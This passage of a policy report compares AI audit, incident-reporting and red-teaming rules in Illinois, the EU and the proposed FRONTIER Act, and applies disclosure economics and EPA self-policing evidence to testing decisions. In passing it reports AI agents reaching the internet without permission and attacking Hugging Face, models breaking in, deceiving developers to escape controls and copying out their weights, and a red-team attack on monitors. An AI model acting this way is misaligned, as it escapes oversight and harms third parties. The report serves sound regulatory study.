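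The other exception applies when the company has searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Some such exception is hard to avoid while so few organisations can do the work. But a company could offer a short window, poor access or unattractive terms on publication and then report that nobody suitable had accepted. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would need to examine the offer as well as the replies.

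External evaluators under the code test the model but don't certify that the company has complied with the law, which is for the Commission to judge. If a company's documents are insufficient, the Commission can itself evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Outsiders the developer didn't choose can therefore test a model, but this is a power to investigate rather than a routine check before release.

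### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest of any bill to combining all four duties. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that they drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act.

The first of the bill's two checks is an annual compliance audit, worded much like the Illinois one. It would apply to developers that over the previous three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, so a company with relatively little revenue but a huge training budget would face a federal audit but not an Illinois one. The federal auditor would have access to staff and systems as well as documents. The audit would cover only compliance with the developer's framework, whereas the Illinois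 audit also covers the developer's transparency reports and the truth of its public statements. Unlike Illinois, the federal government could set minimum requirements for frameworks, so it could in principle outlaw the promise of 30 attempts.

The other check would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, including for models used only inside the company. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier another seven to give an opinion on that response. If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have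 to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

Under these rules, a verifier could fail the developer in the example outright. But the FRONTIER Act treats mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to weigh, for instance, expected medical progress against a small chance of a pandemic, and the bill provides no method for doing this. A developer with very optimistic forecasts could defend a considerable risk. In practice, a verifier's decisions would probably depend more on the minimum assessment requirements that the department would have to write.

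The bill's safeguards for independence are stronger than Illinois's. Before granting a licence, the department would have to find that the verifier is independent of the AI industry and that its plan for assessing developers is adequate. It would have to revoke the licence if approved models proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent. Officials could have a disputed redaction reviewed within 30 days, and the department could see the unredacted report. However, developers would still choose their own verifiers from those with a licence.

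None of this is law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. The main dispute is over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The original bill would have stopped states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about risks. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text had not appeared.

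A federal minimum of this kind makes it necessary to ask which law protects people more. The federal bill would cover some developers that Illinois leaves out and add a judgement of adequacy, but its compliance audit is narrower. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objected to the bill's three-year preemption provision at a panel on 1 December because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

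Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but a Republican president would still have to sign any bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for compulsory safety frameworks but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

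### Voluntary federal measures

Until Congress acts, the federal government relies on developers' consent to test their models. Testing under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is voluntary and mainly covers models' hacking skill, so even a developer that took part fully would not have its other safeguards checked.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force and doesn't set a standard for the auditor to apply. A signatory could therefore hire an auditor to examine only a narrow question that is unlikely to reveal problems.

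The Accord may still have some indirect legal effect. Once the Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, a frontier developer that falsely claims its management of catastrophic risk was audited under the Accord could be making the kind of misleading statement the act forbids. But a company that openly ignored the Accord would break no law.

### Which flaws a developer must report

Developers don't have to report most red-team findings as incidents. Illinois requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that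 materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt. A universal jailbreak that testers find before anyone uses it fits none of these categories.

New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days if the incident poses no imminent danger. Signatories of the EU code have between two and 15 days to file an initial report, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company.

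*Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four reporting triggers in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, require no harm. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in 2026, so the incident would probably not have been reportable in Illinois unless the agents' conduct counted as deception of OpenAI. Under the federal bill, it would very likely have counted as loss of control.

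It is less clear whether Google's incidents would have counted, because its model reportedly stopped each time. If they had, Google would have had to report them to the Department of Commerce by about 3 August, more than six weeks before the public learned of them. The public might still not have learned of them sooner, because the reports would be confidential and the department would publish only anonymised totals. Neither the Illinois act nor the federal bill lists a safeguard failure by itself as a reportable incident, so the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters would not have qualified on the known facts.

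Developers must report some test results in other ways. Illinois requires a summary of catastrophic risk assessments with each new model, and usually another summary every three months on the risks from internal use. These summaries can describe results in general terms, without listing individual flaws, as long as they aren't misleading.

### The laws compared

| | Illinois, SB 315 | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | EU Article 55 and code of practice | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verification |
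|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million annual revenue | Much the same developers | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 operations, $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years | Over 10^26 operations, $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in three years |
| What is examined | Compliance with the act's framework and transparency rules | Nothing, by an auditor | The model and its systemic risks | Compliance with the developer's framework | Adequacy of safeguards and governance |
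| Adversarial testing required | No | No | Yes | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The developer | No auditor | The developer chooses the external evaluators | The developer | The developer hires a licensed verifier |
| Who sees the report | The public and state officials, with redactions | No audit report | The AI Office sees the developer's report on the model; the public may get a summary | The public, with redactions; the department gets an unredacted copy | The department and the developer in full; the public with redactions |
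| Protection of findings | Redactions; exemption from public-records requests | Redactions in published documents | Officials' duty of confidentiality | Redactions | Redactions; exemption from public-records requests |
| Start | 2028 | January 2026; January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | One year after enactment | One year after the first suitable verifier gets a licence |

Under both the Illinois law and the federal bill, a developer that newly crosses a threshold has at least 90 days before the audit requirement starts. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor each year and to publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but it sets no deadline for the audit itself, so the public may not see the first reports until well after January 2028.

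### What an audit does for liability

Illinois exempts the state's unredacted copies of audit reports, and any auditor's working papers the state holds, from public-records requests. This exemption is much weaker than legal privilege, because it doesn't stop an injured person's lawyers from demanding the same documents from the developer in a lawsuit. The developer can't avoid such a demand by deleting the full report, because it must keep the report for as long as it offers a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

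The Illinois act gives developers no protection from lawsuits in return for a good audit. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, but existing rights and remedies remain. A developer could show a jury a favourable report as evidence of care, but the victim's lawyers would reply that the auditor had checked only whether the company kept its own promises.

California considered going further. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, which summarises an early version of the bill, describes a legal framework that could protect developers from liability in lawsuits over models that an approved organisation had certified. That would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also make the certifier's standards critical. If a certifier accepted 30 attempts as enough, a victim could lose a claim because of a test that proved very little.

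The FRONTIER Act would make a licensed verifier immune from claims over harm from catastrophic risks in the models it assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Few firms could survive a lawsuit over a catastrophe, so without some protection there might be no verifiers to hire. But the immunity would also cover a verifier that was merely careless, so its main reason to be careful would be the threat of losing its licence.

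### How much assurance each law provides

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, which differ in how far a reader can rely on the auditor's conclusion. At Level 1, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and depend heavily on information from the company. At Level 2, they have more non-public information, depend less on what the company tells them and examine the organisation as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 move towards continuous checks that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor, but only at Level 4 could the auditor rule out material deception. Brundage and colleagues treat Level 1 as the best of existing practice and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

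None of the laws refers to these levels, so matching a law to a level takes some judgement. The Illinois audit guarantees roughly Level 1. It examines company-wide controls, as a Level 2 audit would, but auditors have a clear right only to materials, and the developer can restrict note-taking and copying. A developer could choose to offer more.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and Executive Order 14409 require no audit, so none of them reaches an assurance level. An audit under SB 813 or the Accord could reach Level 1 or 2, depending on what the company agrees to. External evaluators under the EU code may get deep access to a model, but they aren't asked to reach a conclusion about the company, so their work provides Level 1 assurance at most.

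The federal compliance audit would come closer to Level 2, because auditors could question staff and inspect systems. Licensed verification is the only scheme designed to reach Level 2 fully. It would be continuous, cover internal models and require verifiers to disclose any material limit on their access. It would still fall short of Level 3 because it doesn't solve the completeness problem, which is that a verifier can request only what it knows to exist.

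## How compulsory audits could change the decision to test

A verifier can examine only the tests that a developer has run, and in most cases the developer decides how much to test. If bad findings do the developer more harm once outsiders can read them, it may choose to test less. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s for goods such as drugs, cars and houses. Most of their results concern a disclosure duty, which is a legal duty to report what one has found. The results also apply to audits, because a bad finding harms the developer in much the same way when an auditor reads its test records and publishes a summary.

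### Why a seller may disclose without a law

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses a box of apples to explain why companies might voluntarily reveal even bad news. The box holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, because buyers will count the apples later. If the seller gives no number on the label, buyers assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the seller promises at least six, buyers assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, however low it is.

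Economists call this process unravelling. A paper by Paul Milgrom from the same year is among the classic treatments of it, according to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017). In AI, the developer with the best safeguards would publish its red-team results, the next best would follow so as not to look worse than it is, and eventually only the worst developer would be silent.

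The argument holds only if sellers know their product's quality, disclosure and checking are free, and buyers draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. Grossman concluded that a disclosure law adds nothing under those conditions. He warned readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution", since unravelling fails when disclosure is costly. Red-team results fit the conditions poorly; for example, customers can't count a model's flaws the way they can count apples.

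Grossman also thought that broad disclosure laws could backfire. A seller that fears a lawsuit over any omission will publish so much that buyers struggle to find what matters. A developer, for example, could list one serious jailbreak among a thousand trivial ones. But he thought broad duties to disclose could be useful when buyers don't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house. Most customers of an AI developer don't know what to ask either.

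### Why a disclosure duty can reduce testing

The apple seller already knows the number, but a developer has to red-team a model to learn its flaws. Theories in which the seller decides whether to test are therefore more relevant.

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) reached the paradoxical result that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". Without a disclosure duty, buyers know the seller could have tested at no cost, so they suspect a bad result if the seller is silent, and the seller might as well test and publish. With an enforceable duty, buyers infer from silence that the seller has no result and treat the product as average, which suits a seller who fears bad news. Bar-Gill and Porat note that this analysis assumes testing is free and leaves out any use of the results to improve the product.

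Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assumed that testing is costly and that consumers can't tell whether a silent firm has tested. Unravelling then stops partway. Suppose, with invented figures, that products' expected harm is spread evenly between 0 and 100 and that half the firms have tested. Firms that find a harm below about 59 publish it, and the rest stay silent. Consumers assume a harm of about 59 for every silent firm, because that group mixes bad products with untested ones, whose average harm is 50. About four in ten of the firms that tested can therefore hide a bad result among the untested firms.

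More firms test when disclosure is voluntary, because the right to stay silent makes a test more valuable to them. A firm that tests can hide a bad result, while a firm that doesn't test suffers because buyers suspect it of hiding one. Consumers therefore get more good news but never learn of the worst results. Polinsky and Shavell show that this can leave society better or worse off, but they found no simple rule for telling which.

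Liability changes the result only if it is strict, meaning that a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Consumers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk, so a disclosure duty makes no difference. If firms pay only when they were careless, they take the required care, pay nothing, and face the same choice about testing as before.

Polinsky and Shavell make two assumptions that matter particularly for red teaming. First, firms choose their level of care before testing, so a test informs buyers but doesn't lead to a safer product. Second, the law doesn't require testing. They note that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure, because a disclosure duty could no longer discourage firms from testing. This is the best theoretical argument for requiring both testing and disclosure, although no regulator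 knows enough to set the right amount of testing for each firm.

Less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to investigate, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. Sellers who can hide bad results may pay for a test because a good result could raise their price, even when nobody will do anything useful with the information.

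Bar-Gill and Porat point out that this conclusion depends on the buyer and seller being equally ignorant before the test. Their example is a homeowner who suspects that there is water under the foundations. If the law requires owners to disclose any survey, those with the strongest suspicions may skip the survey and sell their houses as average ones. Letting owners keep the results private can then produce the better outcome, particularly if the extra surveys lead them to make repairs before the sale. Red teaming fits this case well, since developers can fix the flaws they find before release.

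They also analyse a compromise in which the seller must disclose, but only after signing the contract. This encourages more testing than requiring immediate disclosure, but less than allowing permanent silence. A law that let developers report a flaw after fixing it might have a similar effect.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain serious flaw (*q* = 0.2). A test that always finds it costs *c* = 1, and a fix costs *F* = 5. If the flaw stays in the released model, it costs the developer *L* = 20 in lawsuits, lost customers and emergency work. The developer compares two expected costs:

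- Testing: *c* + *qF* = 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2
- Not testing: *qL* = 0.2 × 20 = 4

It saves money by testing. Now suppose a law makes it report every flaw it finds, including those it fixes, and that each report costs it *D* = 15 in bad publicity and official inquiries. Testing now costs 1 + 0.2 × (5 + 15) = 5, so the developer stops. The two choices cost the same when

*D* = *L* − *F* − *c*/*q* = 20 − 5 − 5 = 10

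Above that figure, the law produces no reports from this developer and leaves the flaw in place.

A testing duty restores the test, but it doesn't give the developer an incentive to find the flaw. At *D* = 15, fixing and reporting the flaw costs 20, the same as leaving it in the model. The developer saves nothing by finding it, so it picks the weakest test the law allows. If *D* were higher, the developer would prefer a test that finds nothing, even if a better one were free.

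Developers can also run a weaker test instead of none. Suppose this test costs 0.1 but finds the flaw only half the time. The table gives the developer's expected cost for each choice.

| Cost of reporting (*D*) | Full test | Weak test | No test | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 | Full test |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 | Full test |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | Weak test |
| 15 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | No test, or the weak test if the law requires one |

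The developer switches to the weak test once *D* passes 6, well before it would have stopped testing if the full test were its only option, and keeps running the weak test until *D* reaches 14. An excessive reporting cost would therefore probably lead developers to run worse tests before it led them to stop testing, and a regulator that only counted tests would miss this change.

Lawmakers can lower *D* by keeping reports of fixed flaws confidential, though the public would then learn less. They can also make it more expensive for developers not to look for flaws. If the developer expected an additional fine of 10 for any unfixed flaw that a full test would have found, then at *D* = 15 the full test would cost 5.0, the weak test 5.1 and no test 6.0.

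Rewards for clean results are riskier. At *D* = 15, a reward worth 2 would cut the expected cost of the full test to 3.4. But the weak test misses half the flaws, so it produces a clean result more often, and its expected cost would fall to 2.3. A reward encourages better testing only if outsiders can tell a full test from a weak one.

### Avoiding knowledge

A developer can avoid findings without cancelling its red team. It can give testers only two days, stop an exercise after the first few flaws or leave its logs unread. Anthropic held the records of its models' break-ins for months before anyone searched them, though nothing suggests that it was trying to avoid finding out. If a company has to report a problem only once it knows about it, a company that searches its records takes on duties that a rival avoids by not searching.

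The developers that most suspect a flaw can have the strongest incentive to skip the full test. In the example, at *D* = 20, the test adds 2 to a developer's expected costs if the chance of a flaw is 20%, and 3.5 if the chance is 50%. When *D* is below 15, a developer that thinks a flaw is likely gains more from the test than one that thinks a flaw is unlikely.

The main reply is that developers can seldom stay ignorant of their models' flaws for long. Users, criminals, independent researchers and government testers all probe released models, and a developer suffers the consequences of an unfixed flaw whoever finds it. Protecting uninvited testers therefore adds findings and also gives developers more reason to test first, because they expect others to expose what they miss. This works less well for models that a company uses only internally, because outsiders can't probe them.

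Harsher penalties for hiding results are a less certain remedy. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) studies a seller who must pay buyers damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of being caught rises, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for the asset when the seller stays silent. A fine paid to the state wouldn't have this effect, so the result is weaker evidence against fines than against damages paid to customers.

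### Testing only what is audited

A red team has limited time, and managers will want it used on whatever the auditor examines. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples of narrow testing rules. US regulations require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

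Such rules go out of date much faster for AI. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) points out that in less than a year ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model, learned to interpret images and gained an image generator. An audit standard written for the original product wouldn't have covered these changes. The paper also cites AutoGPT, a program from 2023 that linked several copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps. Earlier audits hadn't tested for this because people had assumed a model that only produced text couldn't do it.

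Manheim and colleagues call the creation of audit standards "actively harmful" because it multiplies inconsistent rules that soon become obsolete. They would prefer a permanent board that keeps revising the methods, and audits that cover the whole development process. The charge of harm seems too broad, because a fixed standard is likely to improve the worst developers' testing, though it may weaken the best developers' testing. For example, a developer that moves 600 of its 1,000 hours of open-ended red teaming to an official checklist will probably find fewer unexpected flaws, but one that did no red teaming before will find more, even with a mediocre checklist.

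Developers may also prefer tests that reveal little. According to *Test Design*, an economic analysis of certification, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and a higher pass mark would make the market work better. A developer gets no credit on a pass/fail test for doing more than the minimum.

Unpredictable audits would make it harder for companies to prepare only for the test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to adjust their scope as problems emerge and to protect their criteria from gaming. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced reviews, timed by the evaluator, among the options for embedded assessments. But a company that faces penalties is entitled to know what the law expects of it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law, argues that an agency can't rewrite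 binding requirements at will and should consult the public first. A law could make audits unpredictable and still give companies clear requirements if it made the subjects and the minimum effort public but kept the attacks secret.

### Moving tests under lawyers

A developer worried that its test reports will be used against it can have lawyers commission the tests to try to keep the reports confidential. Courts often refuse this protection for routine testing, but a developer may still think it worth trying. Suppose the arrangement lowers the expected cost of reporting in the example from 15 to 5, but raises the cost of a fix from 5 to 8 because engineers get the details late. The full test then costs 1 + 0.2 × (8 + 5) = 3.6. This is more than the original 2 but less than the 4 for not testing, so the developer tests.

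If a law closed this route and left the reporting cost at 15, the developer would stop running the full test. Lawyers can make testing slower and less useful, as they did in investigations of data breaches, but a nervous company might not test at all without them.

The effect of a disclosure duty also depends on its wording. A duty to hand over test reports encourages a developer to write none, or to leave them with counsel. A duty to state whether the model has any known flaw of a defined kind is harder to avoid, since legal privilege covers communications and not the facts behind them. Bar-Gill and Porat observe that a legal right to hide bad results does little for a seller if buyers can demand a truthful answer about whether it investigated and what it found. An auditor with the power to ask staff that question could learn much of what the lawyers' files contain. But the developer would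 then face the full reporting cost again, so lawmakers who stop developers from using lawyers to hide results also need to lower that cost or require the test.

### Choosing a lenient auditor

As with evaluators, a developer that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one even if all of them are honest. Suppose there are five competent auditors, each with an independent 50% chance of approving a mediocre testing programme. The chance that at least one would approve it is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%, so a developer that can learn the auditors' views before hiring would almost always find a favourable one. If a regulator picked the auditor at random, the chance of approval would be 50%.

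The small size of the market adds to the pressure. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, so an auditor that did equal business with each would lose a fifth of that business by offending one.

Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, along with conflict-of-interest rules much like those suggested for embedded evaluators. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They would also create an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit US public companies.

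Khan suggests rotating auditors and having them selected independently, but also asks why they should be private. Governments usually accredit private assessors because there are too many assessments for officials to do, but five companies would hardly need that many. Government assessors would have no clients to lose. However, the government would need to recruit them from the developers being assessed, which pay much more and might later hire them back. Government assessors could also fall behind, and under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if the government missed the deadline for evaluating it. Developers would therefore face less scrutiny when officials were busy.

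A single private certifier would also end shopping, but according to the analysis in *Test Design*, a certifier with a monopoly sets a higher standard and reduces testing to earn more.

### The penalty for volunteering

Compulsory audits could also increase testing by removing a disadvantage of volunteering for outside review. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer that invites outsiders in loses staff time, exposes its intellectual property and risks having assessors uncover something damaging. A closed rival avoids all of this, and the public hears only about the volunteer's flaws. In March 2026, for instance, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. No other frontier developer had yet hosted such a review, so a careless reader could have concluded that Anthropic's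 monitoring was the worst in the industry.

A simple game, again with invented figures, illustrates the problem. Two developers each gain 2 from holding an open review, through trust and early repairs. If only one holds an open review, it loses customers worth 5 to the other, which looks safer. The table shows one developer's gains and losses.

| | Rival is open | Rival is closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is open** | 2 | −3 |
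| **Developer is closed** | 5 | 0 |

Each developer does better by staying closed, whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 0. A law that required both to be open would give each a payoff of 2.

Such a law could also reduce the reporting cost in the earlier example, because part of that cost comes from being the only company with a published flaw. If universal reporting lowered *D* from 15 to 5, the developer would go back to the full test. A reporting duty may therefore discourage testing much less when it applies to every company than when it applies to only one.

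The conduct of developers in 2026 only partly fits this argument. Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators before OpenAI did, and it would have had little commercial reason to go first if openness always cost more than it earned. It may have cared about safety for its own sake, expected a law, or hoped that rivals would feel obliged to follow. Charnock and colleagues also report that the heads of xAI and Microsoft have expressed general support, but a company can do that without incurring the penalty, which comes from hosting a review.

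The penalty also depends on customers wrongly taking a company's silence as a sign that its models are safe. The buyers in Grossman's model would take silence as a bad sign and punish the closed company. Ordinary users probably won't do this, but large customers might. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy and decide which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies. A developer that wanted government contracts would then gain from openness even without a general duty.

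Compulsory audits help only among the companies they cover, and only if the audits are comparable. A law like Illinois's, which judges each developer against its own promises, would no longer penalise developers for being open, but it would penalise them for making precise promises. Common minimum tests would avoid this but raise costs for newcomers. Khan describes audit and evaluation requirements as a "tollbooth" at the point where a start-up becomes a frontier developer. The added costs for newcomers may be one reason some large companies support compulsory audits.

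### Where the theory fits frontier developers badly

Frontier developers have reasons to test that the example leaves out. They use successful attacks to train better models, and customers want products that follow instructions and don't leak data. If these benefits were worth 2, the full test at *D* = 15 would have a net cost of 3 instead of 5, and the developer would run it despite the reporting duty. But the benefits come mainly from finding failures that customers notice. Finding out whether a model can help with a biological weapon does little to improve the product for customers.

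Even with no reporting duty, the developer in the example has no financial reason to run the full test for a flaw with a chance below 1 in 15, or about 6.7%. A reporting cost of 5 raises that threshold to 10%, so the duty discourages the full test only for flaws with a chance between 6.7% and 10%. The developer wouldn't have looked for rarer flaws anyway, and only a testing duty, a subsidy or a larger penalty can change that.

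The developer also bears only a small part of the harm from the worst flaws, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A catastrophe that did 1,000 in damage might cost the developer only 20. Polinsky and Shavell's result for strict liability assumes that the company compensates everyone it harms. It also assumes that the buyers are the people at risk, but the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic may never have used the AI model, so customers could know about the danger and keep buying. Shavell's worry about wasteful testing also has less force here, because a test can lead to a repair as well as a better price for the seller.

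The theory also treats an untested product as average. Every model in the large public competitions failed, so nobody should assume that an untested frontier model is free of flaws. Not testing therefore does little to protect a developer from general suspicion, but it can still prevent a record of a specific flaw, which a plaintiff would use.

Finally, Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor can establish whether a silent firm has tested. An assessor with employee-like access might be able to, at least for the systems it can see. Firms with bad results could then no longer pass as untested, and unravelling could start again without a disclosure law. But a firm that hadn't tested could also prove that it wasn't concealing bad results, and buyers would treat its product as average. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, this would weaken the incentive to test, just as a disclosure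 duty does. So if auditors can report that a developer didn't test, a rule or customers need to treat not testing as a failure.

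## Evidence from industries with compulsory audits and tests

Economic theory can explain why a reporting duty might discourage testing, but not how often it does. No law has yet put a frontier developer through a compliance audit, so the closest evidence comes from other industries. Four schemes involved choices that AI lawmakers also face. A US agency cuts fines for companies that report their own violations. The Indian state of Gujarat changed who chooses and pays pollution auditors. EU law requires large financial firms to undergo simulated attacks whose results stay confidential. US pilots report their mistakes to an agency that can't punish them. Only Gujarat tested its design in a randomised experiment, so the evidence from the other three is weaker.

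### Lower fines for companies that report their own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995 to encourage companies to look for their own breaches of environmental law. The policy reduces the fine for companies that find a violation themselves, report it and correct it, but it doesn't require anyone to audit. *Incentives for Self-Policing* (EPA, 2000) gives the revised terms, and the agency was still offering the same main incentive two decades later (EPA, 2021).

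Fines under US environmental law have two parts. One recovers what the company saved by breaking the rules, for instance by putting off the purchase of a filter. The other, the "gravity-based" part, is the punishment. The EPA waives the whole punishment if the company meets nine conditions:

1. It found the violation systematically, through an audit or a compliance system.
2. It looked voluntarily, and not because a law, permit or settlement required that check.
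3. It told the EPA in writing within 21 days.
4. It did so before the government or a complainant had found the problem or was about to.
5. It corrected the violation within 60 days, or gave notice that it needed longer, and repaired any harm.
6. It agreed to prevent a recurrence.
7. It had not committed much the same violation at that site in the past three years.
8. The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no existing order or settlement.
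9. It cooperated with the EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the first gets a 75% reduction. In both cases the EPA generally won't recommend prosecuting the company, though individual managers can still face charges. The company loses this protection if its managers were wilfully blind to the violation.

The EPA's 21-day period starts when any employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. A similar rule for AI would remove much of the argument about when a developer "knew". If the EPA's terms had applied when an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission, around 26 May 2026, the deadline would have been about 16 June, almost four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

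An invented example shows which violations the policy is likely to reveal. A factory has saved $40,000 by delaying a repair, and the punitive part of the fine would be $100,000.

| What happens | What the factory pays |
|---|---|
| It finds the violation in an audit and reports it | $40,000 |
| It finds the violation by chance and reports it | $65,000 |
| It says nothing and an inspector catches it | $140,000 |
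| It says nothing and nobody notices | Nothing |

If the factory cares only about money, it does better to report a violation found in its audit only when the chance of getting caught is above 29%, or 46% if it found the violation by accident. Both thresholds would be higher if staying silent let the factory avoid paying for the repair. But the EPA may also waive the first part of the fine when the violation saved the company a trivial amount. Filing a form late saves almost nothing, so reporting a late form found in an audit costs the company almost nothing.

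Companies have reported mostly that kind of violation. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that regulators detected by ordinary means. They examined every case in the policy's public docket from 1994 to 1999. According to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, they found that over 90% of the disclosed violations were failures of reporting and record-keeping. They suggested that companies keep quiet about significant violations because the policy is a bad deal for them.

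The policy's conditions may explain part of this pattern. Companies often detect excess emissions with monitors that the law requires, and the second condition excludes whatever those monitors find. The eighth condition excludes the most harmful violations, although the EPA said in 2000 that it had never used the clauses on serious harm and danger to refuse a company. The docket shows that the number of disclosures is a poor measure of the policy's success, but given these conditions, it doesn't prove that companies found serious violations and hid them.

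The EPA had relied partly on such numbers. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and 88% of users who answered a survey said they would use the policy again. Neither figure shows how many violations companies would have found or corrected anyway, and the survey left out companies that had looked at the terms and not disclosed. The Society of Environmental Journalists reports that the number of companies disclosing violations peaked in 2005 and then fell substantially for two years. In August 2008, the EPA announced two initiatives to reverse the decline and attract reports of more serious violations.

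### Fear of inspectors and the protection of audit reports

The threat of inspection seems to explain many of the disclosures. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced an inspection or enforcement action, or the EPA had singled them out for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also reported more. Other researchers found no such link with inspections, so the result isn't settled, but it fits the arithmetic above and what companies have said about their motives. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, which the EPA cites, more than 90% of the companies that ran audits said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did.

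Some states offered companies more protection than the EPA did. Their privilege laws keep audit reports from investigators and courts, and their immunity laws waive penalties for violations that a company reports. The EPA opposes both. It argues that privilege can keep people harmed by a violation from learning what caused it and how much damage it did. Federal courts had unanimously refused to recognise such a privilege in government investigations. The EPA says it doesn't routinely ask for audit reports but may do so if it has independent evidence of a violation.

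Toffel found some evidence that immunity laws led companies to report more violations, but no evidence that privilege laws did. This suggests that companies respond more to a smaller penalty than to a promise of secrecy, which bears directly on the dispute about confidential red teaming. But the finding concerns how often companies reported violations, so privilege could still have led some of them to run more audits or write franker reports.

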